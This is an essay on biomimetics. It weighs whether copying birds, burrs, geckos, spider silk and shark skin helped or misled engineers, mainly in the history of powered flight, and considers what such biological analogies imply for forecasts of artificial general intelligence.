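# When copying biology helped and misled engineers, and what it implies for AGI forecasts

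## What it means to copy biology

Biomimetics is the practice of solving technical problems with knowledge taken from living things. Engineers have modelled adhesives on the feet of geckos, aircraft controls on the wings of birds, and computer programs on networks of nerve cells. *Clarity Amidst Ambiguity* (Huber and Müssig, 2025) sorts 1,259 research abstracts by the kind of borrowing they describe, and notes that writers use "biomimetics", "bionics", "biomimicry" and "bioinspiration" more or less interchangeably. Biomimetics has the firmest definition of the four. The international standard ISO 18458 defines it as abstracting knowledge from a biological model, transferring it to a technical problem and applying it there.

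People also use biology as evidence in engineering without copying it. They argue that a machine must be possible because an animal already does the same task, or they estimate how much power the machine will need by measuring the animal. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, often rely on such arguments because the human brain already has that range of ability.

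An organism can be useful to an engineer in three ways. It is a blueprint when engineers reproduce some part of how it works. It is an existence proof when it shows that a capability is physically possible, but not how to build it or when anyone will. And it is a source of estimates when someone uses a biological quantity, such as the power of a muscle or the number of signals in a brain, to guess what a machine will need. Forecasters call such a quantity a biological anchor.

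### One bird, three arguments

Wilbur and Orville Wright, who in 1903 made the first powered, sustained and controlled flight, used birds in more than one of these ways. Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears* reproduces a letter of May 1900 in which Wilbur wrote that buzzards tipped by a gust roll level by twisting the tips of their wings, the rear edge of one going up and the other down. The brothers used the bird as a blueprint when they built gliders whose wings twisted in the same way.

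Wilbur Wright said in a 1909 court deposition that when he and his brother took up the problem in 1899, people treated human flight as the standard of impossibility. The brothers came to doubt this because insects, fish, reptiles, birds and mammals, with very different bodies, were all flying every day. This is an existence proof, and it requires no knowledge of how any of those animals stays up. The variety matters because if only one species flew, a sceptic could suspect some peculiarity of its body. *Convergence and Reducibility as Transferability Filters in Biomimetic Design* (Polašek, 2026) makes a related point about biological materials: when distant lineages independently arrive at similar solutions, the solution more probably reflects physics or chemistry than an accident of descent.

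*Flying*, an anonymous subscriber's letter printed in Scientific American in 1853, proposed using birds to estimate how much power flight requires. It asked naturalists to measure the ratio of the power a bird spends on propulsion to its weight. The subscriber reasoned that any flying ship with a lower ratio would fail, so inventors could rule out a design by calculation before building it. The editor liked the idea and added that the comparison should also include the bird's food and the machine's fuel.

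These arguments can succeed or fail separately. One nineteenth-century case against the flying machine held that natural selection has never produced a flying animal much heavier than fifty pounds, that a machine with its fuel and engineer must weigh at least 300, and that it therefore cannot fly. The premise about animals holds at best for those alive today, since by most estimates the largest pterosaurs, extinct flying reptiles, weighed several hundred pounds. The conclusion about machines was also wrong. In *How We Made The First Flight* (1913), Orville Wright recalled that the brothers' engine let them plan for 750 or 800 pounds with the operator aboard. Animal weights were a badly wrong guide to the limit for machines, but flying animals still proved that flight was possible. This existence proof had a gap, however, because a buzzard proves that flight is possible only at the weight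 of a buzzard. The Wrights also had to assume that the same thing would work on a larger scale, and then test it.

The subscriber's ratio also has a weakness, because it is a strict requirement only if the machine needs as much power per pound as the bird does. Wilbur took the soaring buzzard as evidence that a flyer could partly do without a motor.

The biologist Steven Vogel, in *Nature's Swell, But Is It Worth Copying?* (2003), gives several reasons why an organism's trade-offs differ from a machine's. Natural selection has no foresight. It alters designs in small steps, can hardly ever move an invention from one lineage to another, and has to work with the materials available. No known organism makes metal parts or runs a heat engine, and heat engines can be more efficient than muscle and produce more power for their weight. In *Biomimetics* (2006), Vincent and colleagues used TRIZ, a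 Russian system for classifying solutions to problems, and found only 12% similarity between the principles that biology and technology use. The figure depends on how TRIZ classifies solutions, so it is better treated as a rough sign of low similarity than as a measurement.

Vogel's discussion of spider silk shows the difference between a blueprint and an existence proof. Silk absorbs far more energy per kilogram before breaking than steel or Kevlar, mostly because it stretches so far. So a material with that combination of properties can exist. Spiders make it from precisely ordered chains of amino acids, which manufacturers were bad at producing in bulk. Vogel advised looking for a substitute better suited to factories, since nothing suggests that the spider's method is the only one.

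### Form, mechanism, principle, or the whole thing

An engineer who wants a blueprint from biology still has to decide what to copy. The shallowest choice is outward form, such as the outline of a wing or its feathers. A deeper choice is the biological mechanism, the particular parts and processes the organism uses to do the job, such as a flapping wing or a twisting wing tip. Deeper still is the functional principle, the general relation that makes the mechanism work and that very different parts could also satisfy. Lift from air moving over a wing is one such principle, and feathers are one of many ways to use it.

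The Wrights' patent fight depended on this distinction between mechanism and principle. *The Critical Twist* (Callander, 1989) recounts how the aircraft builder Glenn Curtiss left the wings rigid and fitted small movable surfaces, called ailerons, between them. When one went up, the other went down, which had the same effect as twisting the wings. Curtiss had dropped the buzzard's mechanism but kept its principle of making the air act unequally on the two sides. He argued in court that the Wrights could patent their mechanical means but not the principle.

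Copying form alone often fails to reproduce the function. Polašek points out that a coating can look like a lotus leaf without shedding water like one. Engineers have had more success with gecko adhesion. The gecko's foot divides its contact area among many fine fibres, and its grip depends on their diameter, proportions, tip shape and stiffness. None of these properties requires a living gecko, and engineers have reproduced the effect in patterned polymers, though the copies still lose performance with dirt and repeated use. Salamanders regrow limbs through the joint work of many cell types and an immune system, which nobody can reduce to a short list of parameters. Polašek's test is whether the function survives separation from the organism. The review covers only biomaterials, but the test makes sense for wings and brains as well.

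The principle to copy is hard to identify. Alemzadeh (2025), in *Innovative Bionics Product Life-Cycle Management Methodology Framework with Built-In Reverse Biomimetics*, reports that reviewers of the field list choosing the wrong feature of the organism as a common fault, and that specialists consider abstraction the hardest step.

Engineers can try to avoid that step by copying everything. Huber and Müssig added a category called "bioreplication" because they found so many abstracts in which researchers replicated a biological structure without clearly abstracting a principle. Their example is a scaffold for growing tissue, printed as an exact copy of the shell of a diatom, a single-celled alga. Engineers who copy a whole system don't need to know why it works, but they must reproduce every part that matters. Because they don't know which parts those are, they have to err on the side of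 copying too many. Whole brain emulation, software that would reproduce a particular brain's behaviour by simulating its parts, is the most ambitious plan of this type.

### Helped and misled, compared with what?

Biology helped engineers if they got a working machine sooner, or a better one, than they would have without it, and misled them if they got one later or got a worse one. A likeness between a machine and an animal doesn't show that biology did either, because an engineer can borrow a feature that makes no difference.

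We usually can't observe what engineers would have built without a biological example, but psychologists can make a similar comparison in a laboratory. In *The effects of biological examples in idea generation* (2010), Wilson, Rosen and colleagues compared people who saw biological examples while thinking up designs with people who saw human-engineered examples and people who saw none. *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources* (Chan, 2014) summarises the result. Examples from a distant field, such as biology, did not lead to more novel ideas than examples from a nearby field, but only the nearby examples reduced the variety of ideas. This mildly supports looking at animals, but because the experiment tested only ideas, it is little evidence about machines that took decades to build.

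We can't test whether Wilbur would have thought of twisting wings without watching birds. The nearest substitute is an inventor who reached the same device by another route. During the patent suits Chanute, the gliding enthusiast to whom Wilbur had written about the buzzards, said that the bare idea of twisting wings was old, and pointed to an 1897 patent of the French inventor Louis-Pierre Mouillard. If others already had the idea, the buzzards made less difference than Wilbur's letter suggests. But a New York court held that Mouillard's system turned down one wing tip at a time to steer, and would have upset an aircraft's balance. Mouillard had also spent years watching soaring birds, so his patent is poor evidence of what people would have invented without them.

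An inventor's own account may not settle whether an invention copied biology. Wilbur Wright credited buzzards. Years later, Orville could think of nothing original that the brothers had learned from birds, and compared watching them to watching a conjuror, whose trick one sees only after learning how it works. Callander adds that Wilbur found a practical way to twist a wing while playing with an empty inner-tube box in the bicycle shop. These accounts could both be true if the principle came from birds and the means of applying it came from the box. But by 1909 the brothers were in litigation over when and how they had hit on the idea, so they had reason to care which story people believed. Wilbur's letter of 1900 deserves more weight because he wrote it before the litigation, though he had already tried the idea on a kite and so was also describing the discovery in hindsight.

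Inventors with nothing at stake can also be wrong about where their ideas came from. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person holding one to reach the other. One solution, which was hard to find, was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked past, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, reported picturing monkeys swinging from trees. Some participants had earlier been shown a decoy hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which Maier had found to be useless. All of them credited the decoy and denied that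 the real hint had helped.

Later critics argued that people can sometimes identify what caused their own thinking, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's studies supported them. This is a reason not to dismiss inventors' testimony. But an inventor may sincerely credit an animal after the fact because it makes a memorable explanation.

Knowing that biology inspired an invention doesn't tell us how much sooner the invention arrived as a result. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but improvements in engines' power-to-weight ratio determined the decade. If he is right, birds could have helped the Wrights a great deal while barely changing when the aeroplane was invented.

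### Counting computation

Power per pound was the natural measure of what flight required, but AGI forecasters mostly count arithmetic operations. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second, so a computer working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 1,000 seconds performs 10¹⁸ FLOP.

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In training, a computer feeds the network examples and adjusts the parameters over and over to improve its output. The total FLOP this takes is the training compute. Running the finished network is a separate and continuing expense, which one can state in FLOP/s. For language models a common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in training,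 and two FLOP per parameter for each token when the model runs. A model with 10¹¹ parameters that trains on 10¹³ tokens therefore needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Running one copy at 50 tokens a second takes only 10¹³ FLOP/s. At that rate, the copy would take about 19,000 years to use as much computation as its training did.

Biological anchors for AGI are easy to misread without this distinction. An estimate of the brain's activity in FLOP/s suggests what hardware a finished AGI might run on, but not how much computation it would take to train one. To estimate that, the forecaster has to decide what in biology corresponds to training. If it is one person's upbringing, thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that works at R FLOP/s performs about R × 10⁹ FLOP in that time. If it is the whole of evolution, the total is vastly larger.

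### Which use of biology carries a date?

An existence proof shows that something is possible, but it does not seem to help predict when engineers will achieve it. Birds proved that flight was possible as well in 1500 as in 1900. Using biology as a blueprint may shorten the work, but nobody can say in advance how long it will take to understand the organism, or whether engineers will need to understand it.

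That leaves biology as a measure of the resources a task needs, which at least gives forecasters a number to compare with a trend. In an essay, Kokotajlo imagines two forecasters. One, in the late 1800s, predicts aeroplanes within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power for their weight. The other, today, predicts AGI within a few years of computers being able to train a network the size of a human brain for the length of a human life. In the essay's engine data, the first flights happened around the time engines matched bird muscle. Kokotajlo calls this weak evidence about AI, and wanted to know whether flight was typical of cases where engineers had a living model. A forecaster who dates AGI by the brain must also defend two premises: that the measured quantity is what has been holding engineers back, and that once they have enough of it, the remaining problems will take years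 rather than generations.

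## Flight: what birds taught engineers and where they misled them

Birds gave aircraft designers several ideas, some much better than others. Curving the wing helped, but flapping was a poor way to carry people, and it still had advocates years after the first aeroplane flew. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether birds helped with each part of the aeroplane than whether they helped with the whole.

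### Why flapping is hard for a machine

An ornithopter is an aircraft that flies by flapping its wings, which have to supply both lift, to hold it up, and thrust, to drive it forward against drag. On the downstroke, a bird gets both by tilting the front edge of its wing down, so that the air pushes the wing up and forward. It then has to raise the wing without forcing itself back down. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal (1911), in *Bird flight as a basis of aviation*, translated from his 1889 book, wanted machines to divide the work along the wing as birds do. The broad part near the body would hardly move and carry weight during both strokes, while the tips would beat up and down and pull the machine along. The wing also had to twist, most strongly near the tips, and to bend without a hinge, because a hinge would spoil its shape.

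Muscles suit flapping better than engines do, because a muscle pulls while an internal-combustion engine turns a shaft. According to Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird*, converting rotation into flapping would almost certainly take heavy machinery, such as a large gearbox or a hydraulic system. One such system would not be enough, because a bird's wing has many muscles that move it in several ways at once. A propeller rotates as the engine does and never has to stop and reverse, as a wing does twice in every beat.

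Larger machines also need more power for every pound they weigh. Suppose an engineer doubles every dimension of a flying machine. Its wing area goes up four times and its weight eight times, so each square foot of wing must carry twice the load. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger machine has to fly √2 times as fast, or about 41% faster. If the shape stays the same, drag grows in step with weight, and the power needed is drag multiplied by speed. For a machine of length L,

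power needed ∝ L³ × √L = L³·⁵

A machine twice as long therefore needs about 11 times the power, but an engine or muscle eight times heavier supplies only about eight times as much. The same rule applies to hovering, and the Wrights encountered it as boys. Wilbur built larger and larger copies of a toy helicopter driven by rubber bands, and the largest would not fly at all. Kelly (1943), in *The Wright Brothers*, says that doubling the size requires eight times the power. That figure is too low to explain the failure, because the rubber would also have been eight times heavier and supplied about eight times the power.

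Every aircraft faces this penalty for size, but flapping adds another. George Cayley, a Yorkshire landowner who published a series of articles on flight in 1809 and 1810, pointed out that a large wing has to move as fast as a small one, so each of its beats lasts longer. A small bird is still rising from one stroke when the next begins, but a large machine would have time to fall between strokes. The distance an object falls grows with the square of the time, so an upstroke that lasts twice as long lets the machine fall four times as far.

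Machines can now fly by flapping their wings. John Lienhard's remark in *Wings*, a University of Houston radio essay, that nobody had yet achieved this is out of date. In 2011 the company AeroVironment showed a robot about the size of a hummingbird that hovers by flapping. Full-size machines have achieved much less. In 2010 Todd Reichert pedalled an ornithopter called the Snowbird through the air for 19.3 seconds, after a car had towed it off the ground.

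### Cayley separates lift from thrust

Cayley got around the problem by using one part of the machine to hold it up and another to drive it. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's *George Cayley*, he had understood by 1799 that lift must balance weight and thrust must overcome drag, and an engraved disc in London's Science Museum records the idea.

The full argument is in Cayley, in *On Aerial Navigation*, from 1809, and it starts from birds. Cayley had noticed that large birds, once at full speed, can hold their wings still and skim for some time on a level path. The air must therefore be holding them up without any flapping. He then imagined a cloth surface of 200 square feet which, with its passenger, weighed 200 pounds. A cord holds it at six degrees to a wind of 35 feet per second. Part of the air's push supports the weight, and the rest pulls on the cord with a force of

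200 × tan 6° ≈ 21 pounds.

Cayley wrote that it makes no difference whether the wind blows against the surface or something drives the surface through still air. Any device that pulled or pushed with 21 pounds of force could therefore replace the cord, and it need not look like a wing.

Cayley also used birds as data. To find how fast a surface must travel to hold up a pound per square foot, he whirled a one-foot square on a long arm and calculated that air meeting it head-on would press with one pound at about 23.6 feet per second. French experiments had shown that a flat surface at six degrees receives only four-tenths of that pressure. Since pressure grows with the square of speed, a surface at that angle would have to travel at 23.6 ÷ √0.4, or about 37 feet per second, to hold up the same weight. But a rook, which weighs about a pound for each square foot of wing, skims at about 34.5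 feet per second, and Cayley was convinced that it holds its wing at a much smaller angle than six degrees. He suspected that the wing's hollow underside provided the extra support, and he based his design speed on the rook.

Birds helped Cayley less with propulsion. In 1796 he had made a toy from two corks, each with four feathers slanted like windmill sails, which spun in opposite directions and rose to the ceiling. He already had a kind of propeller, yet in his 1810 article he calculated that a wing beating obliquely, as in nature, had an advantage of more than ten to one over a surface pushed straight back like an oar, and he proposed several ways of making large wings flap. He did expect large craft to carry a good deal of "fixed sail", with only as much moving surface as they needed to climb and get going.

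### Lilienthal measures the curve

Lilienthal measured the effect of a wing's curve, which Cayley had only suspected was important. He mounted a flat surface and a curved one of equal area on a whirling arm and compared the air's push on each at an angle of about 15 degrees. The curved surface gave more lift at the same speed. Lilienthal thought the direction of the force was even more important. When a level wing moves forward and down, as on a downstroke, the air holds it back if it is flat but pushes it forward if it is curved.

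Lilienthal wrote in *The Flying Man*, a report on his gliding in 1893, that he and his brother had deduced the curved wing purely from the flight of birds. They had given up flat wings two decades earlier, and he complained that most experimenters still had not. He asked the head of a French government commission to include curved surfaces in its tests, but the head, Hureau de Villeneuve, declined. Hureau de Villeneuve was also imitating birds, by building mechanical ones that flapped, but he made their wings as flat as he could because he believed flatter wings flew faster.

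One of Lilienthal's design rules was that any efficient flying machine must match the wings of large birds that fly well, in both shape and properties. He allowed between an eighth and a tenth of a square metre of wing per kilogram, close to the figure for larger birds, and set the depth of the curve at about a twelfth of the wing's width, as in a bird. But he treated these numbers as starting points. The Otto Lilienthal Museum's *Otto Lilienthal's (Aeronautical) Bibliography* records that by 1893 practice had led him to flatten the curve to roughly a twentieth of the wing's width.

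Birds also led him to underestimate the power that flight requires. His book estimated that level flight at ten metres per second in calm air would take only 0.27 horsepower. We can check this against his gliding, because the power a glider uses is its weight multiplied by its rate of descent. He reported gliding down at 9 to 10 degrees in calm air, with a total weight of 100 kilograms. At ten metres per second, he would lose about 1.6 metres of height every second, which equals a little over two horsepower, about eight times the book's figure.

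Soaring birds encouraged Lilienthal to think that motors hardly mattered. He wrote in *Our Teachers in Sailing Flight* that the wind alone could supply the power for any kind of independent flight, and he believed that wind in general has a lifting component. Orville Wright noted in a 1919 letter, reproduced by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, that every soaring bird needs rising air. A machine that had to travel anywhere on a calm day would need an engine.

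Lilienthal built engines to flap his gliders' wings. In 1893 he had a two-horsepower steam engine ready for one glider, and he argued in a separate paper that propellers did not combine with soaring the way flapping wings did. He died after a gliding crash in 1896. The Otto Lilienthal Museum observes that he had not substantially improved his distance or control in the three years before the crash.

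### The Wrights and the buzzards

When Wilbur and Orville Wright took up flight in 1899, they thought other people had largely solved the problems of wings and motors, and that the remaining problem was balance. Lilienthal had balanced his gliders by hanging from them and swinging his legs toward whichever wing was rising, and he kept the span to seven metres so that shifting his weight this way would be enough to control them.

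Wilbur Wright thought shifting weight was not enough to keep balance. In his letter of 13 May 1900 about buzzards, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (Wright, 1900), he explained that watching birds had convinced him they right themselves by a more forceful method. He thought they did this mainly by setting their two wings at different angles to the wind, and also by drawing in one wing to reduce its area. He put skill ahead of machinery, because he expected people to match birds in skill and knowledge sooner than they could match nature's machinery. He planned to practise in the air by the hour, whereas Lilienthal had managed about five hours in five years.

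Orville later denied that the brothers had learned anything original from birds, in a letter to Horace Lytle of 27 December 1941 (transcribed in Raab Collection's *One of the Most Oft-Quoted Letters Ever Written About Flight and Invention*). He allowed that birds had been an inspiration, but wrote that the brothers had worked out certain principles first and then watched birds to see whether they used the same ones, which in a few cases they did. Kelly's biography also puts the idea first. In its account, Orville asks himself why an operator could not change the angle of the wing tips, and birds play no part. But Orville authorised the biography and corrected the manuscript, so it does not independently support the letter.

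The brothers' letters conflict less than they seem to. Wilbur wrote that his machine would use the buzzards' principle, but he did not say he got the idea from them. He had already tried it on the kite in 1899, so his letter is consistent with both Orville's order of events and the reverse. A year after that letter, in *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), Wilbur made a remark somewhat like Orville's when he told his audience that a bird has learned balance so thoroughly that people cannot see its skill.

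Some evidence suggests that birds did influence the Wright brothers. The historian Tom Crouch, in Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899*, quotes both brothers as saying that a book on ornithology drew them back to the subject of flight before they built the kite. A later account, Wright Brothers Aeroplane Company's *An Inkling of an Idea*, adds that Wilbur once saw a pigeon manoeuvre too quickly to be shifting its weight, but gives no source. Birds probably helped modestly, by giving Wilbur a reason to look beyond weight-shifting. In 1900 he described this as something he had learned by watching them.

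### From twisted wings to ailerons

Wing warping means twisting the wings so that one side meets the air at a steeper angle, gets more lift and rises. The brothers' first idea was to turn separate sections of the wing instead. Kelly describes Orville's sketch of a wing with a fixed middle third and a movable section on each side, linked by cogs so that when one turned up the other turned down. They gave it up because two-thirds of the weight would have hung on two shafts, leaving the structure weak and not rigid enough.

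The inner-tube box that Wilbur twisted some weeks later suggested a way round this, because its sides stayed stiff lengthwise as it twisted. Two wings, one above the other, could do the same. The rest of the structure came from civil engineering. The Centennial of Flight article describes how wires across the front and back of the 1899 kite formed a Pratt truss, a standard pattern for American bridges.

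Invention & Technology presents warping as a bird's method and contends that designers could arrive at its replacement, the aileron, only by rejecting the bird as a model. Orville's sketch counts against this, because it came before warping and is closer to an aileron than to a buzzard's wing. The brothers preferred warping for structural reasons that held only while wings were thin and flexible. Faster aircraft needed stiff wings, which a pilot could not twist, so designers had to use ailerons whatever they thought about birds.

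### The wind tunnel and the propeller

Their gliding in 1901 convinced the Wright brothers that the existing tables of air pressure were entirely unreliable. That autumn and winter they built a wind tunnel and measured lift, drag and the centre of pressure on small model wings. In a 1919 letter reproduced by the Shapell Manuscript Foundation, Orville wrote that this laboratory work had made the powered machine possible.

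The tunnel was not inspired by birds. Much of the error it exposed came from an eighteenth-century figure for air pressure, usually credited to the engineer John Smeaton, that was about 50% too high. Cayley had already used a whirling arm to measure a value about a fifth lower than Smeaton's, but people kept using the old one for ninety years. The brothers still tested curved wings, as Lilienthal had learned to do from birds, but they chose among the curves by measuring them.

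No bird has a propeller. The Wrights designed theirs by treating each blade as a wing that travels along a spiral, which let them calculate its thrust from their wind tunnel results. Birds contributed indirectly, since a propeller blade is a small curved wing. But the idea of spinning the blade came from windmills, ships' screws and toys, and Lilienthal's devotion to birds had led him away from it.

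Some people still regretted the choice of propellers over flapping wings. In a preface that the Otto Lilienthal Museum reproduces, A. W. Isenthal, who translated Lilienthal's book in 1911, called the propeller inefficient and hoped to interest experimenters in flapping wings again. Isenthal complained that aviators were using motors of 26 to 200 horsepower to lift one or two people. The complaint was fair with regard to fuel, but engines were light enough that aviators had little reason to go back to flapping.

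### Did the bird model hold aircraft back?

The Invention & Technology article argues that the example of birds delayed four improvements: thick wings, wings without outside bracing, vertical tails and stressed-skin bodies. Designers may instead have been waiting for better materials and engines. The article's main evidence for these four delays is that early aircraft resembled birds. It quotes no designer who kept one of the old features because birds had it, and it describes the influence as often unconscious, which makes the claim very hard to test.

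The case that birds misled engineers is strongest for wing thickness. Until near the end of the First World War, nearly all aircraft had thin wings with a concave underside, like a bird's. A thin wing has no room for a deep spar, the beam that runs along the wing and carries the load. A solid beam's strength grows with the square of its depth, so a spar three times as deep is nine times as strong. The American designer Virginius Clark and others eventually tried wings with a flat underside, which performed at least as well and left room for a deeper spar.

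Designers could have arrived at the thin wing without studying birds, though. Air flows differently around a small, slow wing than around a large, fast one, and thin curved wings perform better at small sizes. Lilienthal's early tests used surfaces of no more than half a square metre, and the models in the Wrights' tunnel were only inches long, so anyone who relied on such models would have favoured thin wings. If birds misled designers here, it was because birds are small too.

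The complaint about bracing is odder, because a bird's wing has no struts or wires. Cayley knew this. He admired the hollow quill as a light structure for places where outside bracing is impossible, but he chose diagonal wires because he thought they would make up for clumsy human workmanship. One of his braced wings had an area of 54 square feet and weighed 11 pounds. He estimated that a wing of that area would weigh about 7¾ pounds if built in proportion to a heron's, and 18½ pounds if built in proportion to a water bird's.

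Materials and engines explain fairly well why designers braced wings for so long. Wood and wire made a light, strong wing. The drag of the wires grows with the square of speed, so it mattered less while engines were weak and aircraft were slow. The German engineer Hugo Junkers flew an all-metal aeroplane with thick, unbraced wings in December 1915. Biplanes were widely used into the 1930s, long after designers had seen that a wing did not have to be thin.

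Vertical tails are different because a fin needs no special material or engine. Invention & Technology notes that birds lack them, as did some early aircraft, including Louis Blériot's first designs. But several of the people who studied birds most closely used them. MadeHow's *George Cayley* reports that Cayley's 1804 model had a cross-shaped tail with horizontal and vertical surfaces. In 1893, Lilienthal described a fixed vertical rudder on his glider. The Wrights' 1900 and 1901 gliders had no vertical tail, but the brothers added one in 1902 after finding that warping the wings could swing the nose the wrong way. Even if they had left it out because birds have none, they corrected the mistake after about two years.

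In a stressed-skin body, the outer shell carries most of the load, so the aircraft does not depend on an inner skeleton. According to the Invention & Technology article, this design had to wait for laminated wood, strong sheet aluminium and composites, and the image of a bird's skeleton caused only part of the delay. That image cannot have delayed wooden shells for very long, since the French firm Deperdussin was racing an aeroplane with a moulded wooden shell in 1912. The article also suggests that stressed skin might have spread earlier if designers had modelled aircraft on insects, which have external skeletons, instead of birds.

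The verdicts below use the test of whether engineers got a working or better machine sooner because of birds.

| Feature | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wing with separate thrust | Helped | Skimming birds showed that a still wing can support a flyer |
| Flapping in place of a propeller | Misled | It suits muscles and small bodies, and drew effort away from propellers |
| Curved wing surface | Helped | Study of birds led to it while most experimenters still used flat wings |
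| Flight with little or no motor | Misled | Soaring depends on rising air |
| Wing warping | Undecided, probably helped | The brothers' accounts differ, and the 1900 letter came after the kite |
| Ailerons | Undecided, delay unlikely | A similar design came before warping and failed on structural grounds |
| Thick wings | Undecided | Small test models favoured thin wings too |
| Unbraced wings | Undecided, delay unlikely | Birds' wings have no bracing, and materials and engines explain much of the wait |
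| Vertical tails | Undecided, any delay short | Close students of birds were already using them |
| Stressed-skin bodies | Undecided | Materials account for at least part of the wait |

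## When a biological mechanism works in a machine

Aircraft designers kept the bird's curved wing and dropped its flapping. Cases outside aviation suggest that copying a mechanism tends to work under four conditions. The machine should operate under the same physics as the organism, at a similar size and speed. It should do much the same job. Manufacturers should be able to make the working parts, or a substitute that works the same way. Engineers should also correctly understand how the mechanism works in the organism.

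### Velcro

Velcro meets all four conditions. In 1941, burdock burrs stuck to the Swiss inventor George de Mestral and his dog on a hunting trip (Zimmer, 2025). De Mestral put the burrs under a microscope and saw thousands of tiny hooks. A hook holds a loop of thread the same way it holds a hair, and Velcro's hooks are roughly as small as a burr's. A burr's job is also similar to Velcro's, since it has to grip a passing animal and come off later.

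Finding the right material took longer. A burr needs to grip only once or twice, but a fastener has to open and close thousands of times. A few years after the hunting trip, de Mestral found that nylon would hold a hook shape, and that nylon hooks gripped fabric and peeled away from it. He patented the fastener in 1955.

In *Is traditional engineering the right system with which to manipulate our world?*, Vincent calls Velcro the archetype of biomimetics. But the mechanism it copies from the burr is unusually easy to understand, because it is just a shape that anyone can see through a microscope. Dressmakers had also used hooks and eyes for centuries. The burr added many small hooks that nobody has to line up.

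### Size and purpose

Perricone, Santulli and colleagues (2021), in *Organismal Design and Biomimetics*, warn that many biological structures, such as the gecko's foot, stop working at a different size. Like a wing, the foot has to carry more weight for its area as the animal gets larger. If a climbing robot were shaped like a gecko but ten times as long, each square centimetre of its feet would have to hold ten times as much weight. Designers of larger devices often switch to magnets or suckers, which don't use the gecko's mechanism.

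Zimmer writes that an index-card-sized piece of Geckskin, a gecko-inspired adhesive fabric, can hold 700 pounds to glass. Its inventors achieved this by bonding a soft pad to a stiff fabric, without copying the gecko's hairs.

Spider silk shows that a material's job matters as well as its size. According to Vogel, silk gives back only about 35% of the energy that goes into stretching it. This is ideal for a web, because a springier net would fling the insect out. But the other 65% turns into heat, which makes silk a bad choice for parachute cords, as Zimmer (1998) explains in a review of Vogel's book *Cats' Paws and Catapults*. A spider's thread is thin enough to cool quickly, but a thick cord might overheat and snap.

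We can estimate how hot the cord would get. Vogel's figure for the energy silk absorbs before breaking is 160,000 joules per kilogram, and it takes roughly 1,400 joules to warm a kilogram of silk by one degree. If no heat escaped, a cord stretched almost to breaking would warm by

0.65 × 160,000 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 74°C.

A parachute cord is about a thousand times as thick as a spider's thread, so it has about a thousandth of the surface area per kilogram to lose that heat.

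### Shark skin on aircraft and on swimmers

Tiny tooth-like scales called denticles cover a shark's skin, and on fast sharks they have fine ridges that run along the body. Engineers have copied these ridges as riblets, narrow parallel grooves in a surface. When water or air flows fast over a smooth surface, small swirls carry fast-moving fluid down onto the surface and increase friction. Riblets hold many of these swirls slightly away, so the fast fluid touches mostly the tips of the ridges.

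The best spacing for riblets depends on the fluid and the speed:

best spacing ∝ kinematic viscosity ÷ speed,

where kinematic viscosity is a fluid's viscosity divided by its density. An airliner cruises about 25 times as fast as a shark sprints, which calls for finer grooves. But the thin air at cruising height has nearly 40 times the kinematic viscosity of water, which calls for coarser ones. The two effects almost cancel, and the airliner needs grooves only about one and a half times as wide as the shark's. Air also flows over most of an aircraft in a steady direction, and manufacturers can press grooves into plastic film.

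Riblets do reduce drag on aircraft, but only slightly. *Tribological Behavior of Bioinspired Surfaces* reports a 6% drag reduction from riblets on an Airbus wing. That figure can hardly be for the whole aircraft's drag, because the best laboratory riblets reduce friction by about 10%, and friction makes up only about half of an airliner's drag. Lufthansa Technik and BASF, which make a riblet film for Boeing 777s, say it saves about 1% of fuel.

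Speedo's Fastskin racing suits also imitated shark skin. *Bioinspiration in Fashion* describes how the designers knitted a ribbed surface after studying denticles, and puts the reduction in water friction at 7.5%. However, a swimmer's body twists and bends, so water does not cross the suit in one steady direction. The pattern on one version, the FSII, also has the wrong shape. It has shallow dents about 1.25 millimetres apart, while the ridges on a mako shark are about 0.05 millimetres apart. The dents' depth is only about a tenth of their spacing, and riblets with those proportions have reduced drag by at most 0.5% in tests.

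In 2012, two biologists at Harvard tested real skin from mako and porbeagle sharks, a silicone sheet with riblets, and the FSII fabric. They fixed each material to a thin foil, and a robot flapped the foil like a tail in a tank of flowing water. The robot hung from a nearly frictionless carriage, so the foil could push itself forward. They adjusted the current until the foil stayed in place, at which point the current's speed equaled the foil's swimming speed. They ran nine trials for each combination of surface and movement.

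| Surface | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suit fabric, patterned side out | Same fabric, inner side out | No consistent difference, and sometimes slower |
| Silicone riblets | Same silicone, smooth side out | About 7% faster |
| Shark skin on a flexible foil | Same skin with denticles sanded off | Sanding made it about 12% slower |
| Shark skin on a rigid foil | Same skin with denticles sanded off | Sanding made it about 13% faster |

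In the most striking case, a flexible foil of mako skin swam at 19.7 centimetres per second with its denticles and 16.3 with them sanded off. The denticles helped only when the skin could bend, as it does on a shark. They may increase thrust as well as reduce drag, a possibility that designers of shark-skin products had mostly overlooked. On the flexible foil, a swirl that formed at the front edge stayed about 6 millimetres from the intact skin but more than 14 from the sanded skin, and a closer swirl pulls the foil forward harder.

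Sanding left small stubs, so the comparison surface was not completely smooth, but later tests with artificial denticles also found that denticles could increase speed. The evidence against the suit is less direct, because the foils moved at well under half a metre per second and racing swimmers reach about two metres per second. Some tests of the whole suit found 8 to 15% less drag than an ordinary suit, and others found no significant difference. Even the tests that found less drag don't show that the pattern caused it. *Bioinspiration in Fashion* notes that the suit also squeezed the body into a better shape and had bonded seams that lay flat, and neither feature depends on copying shark skin.

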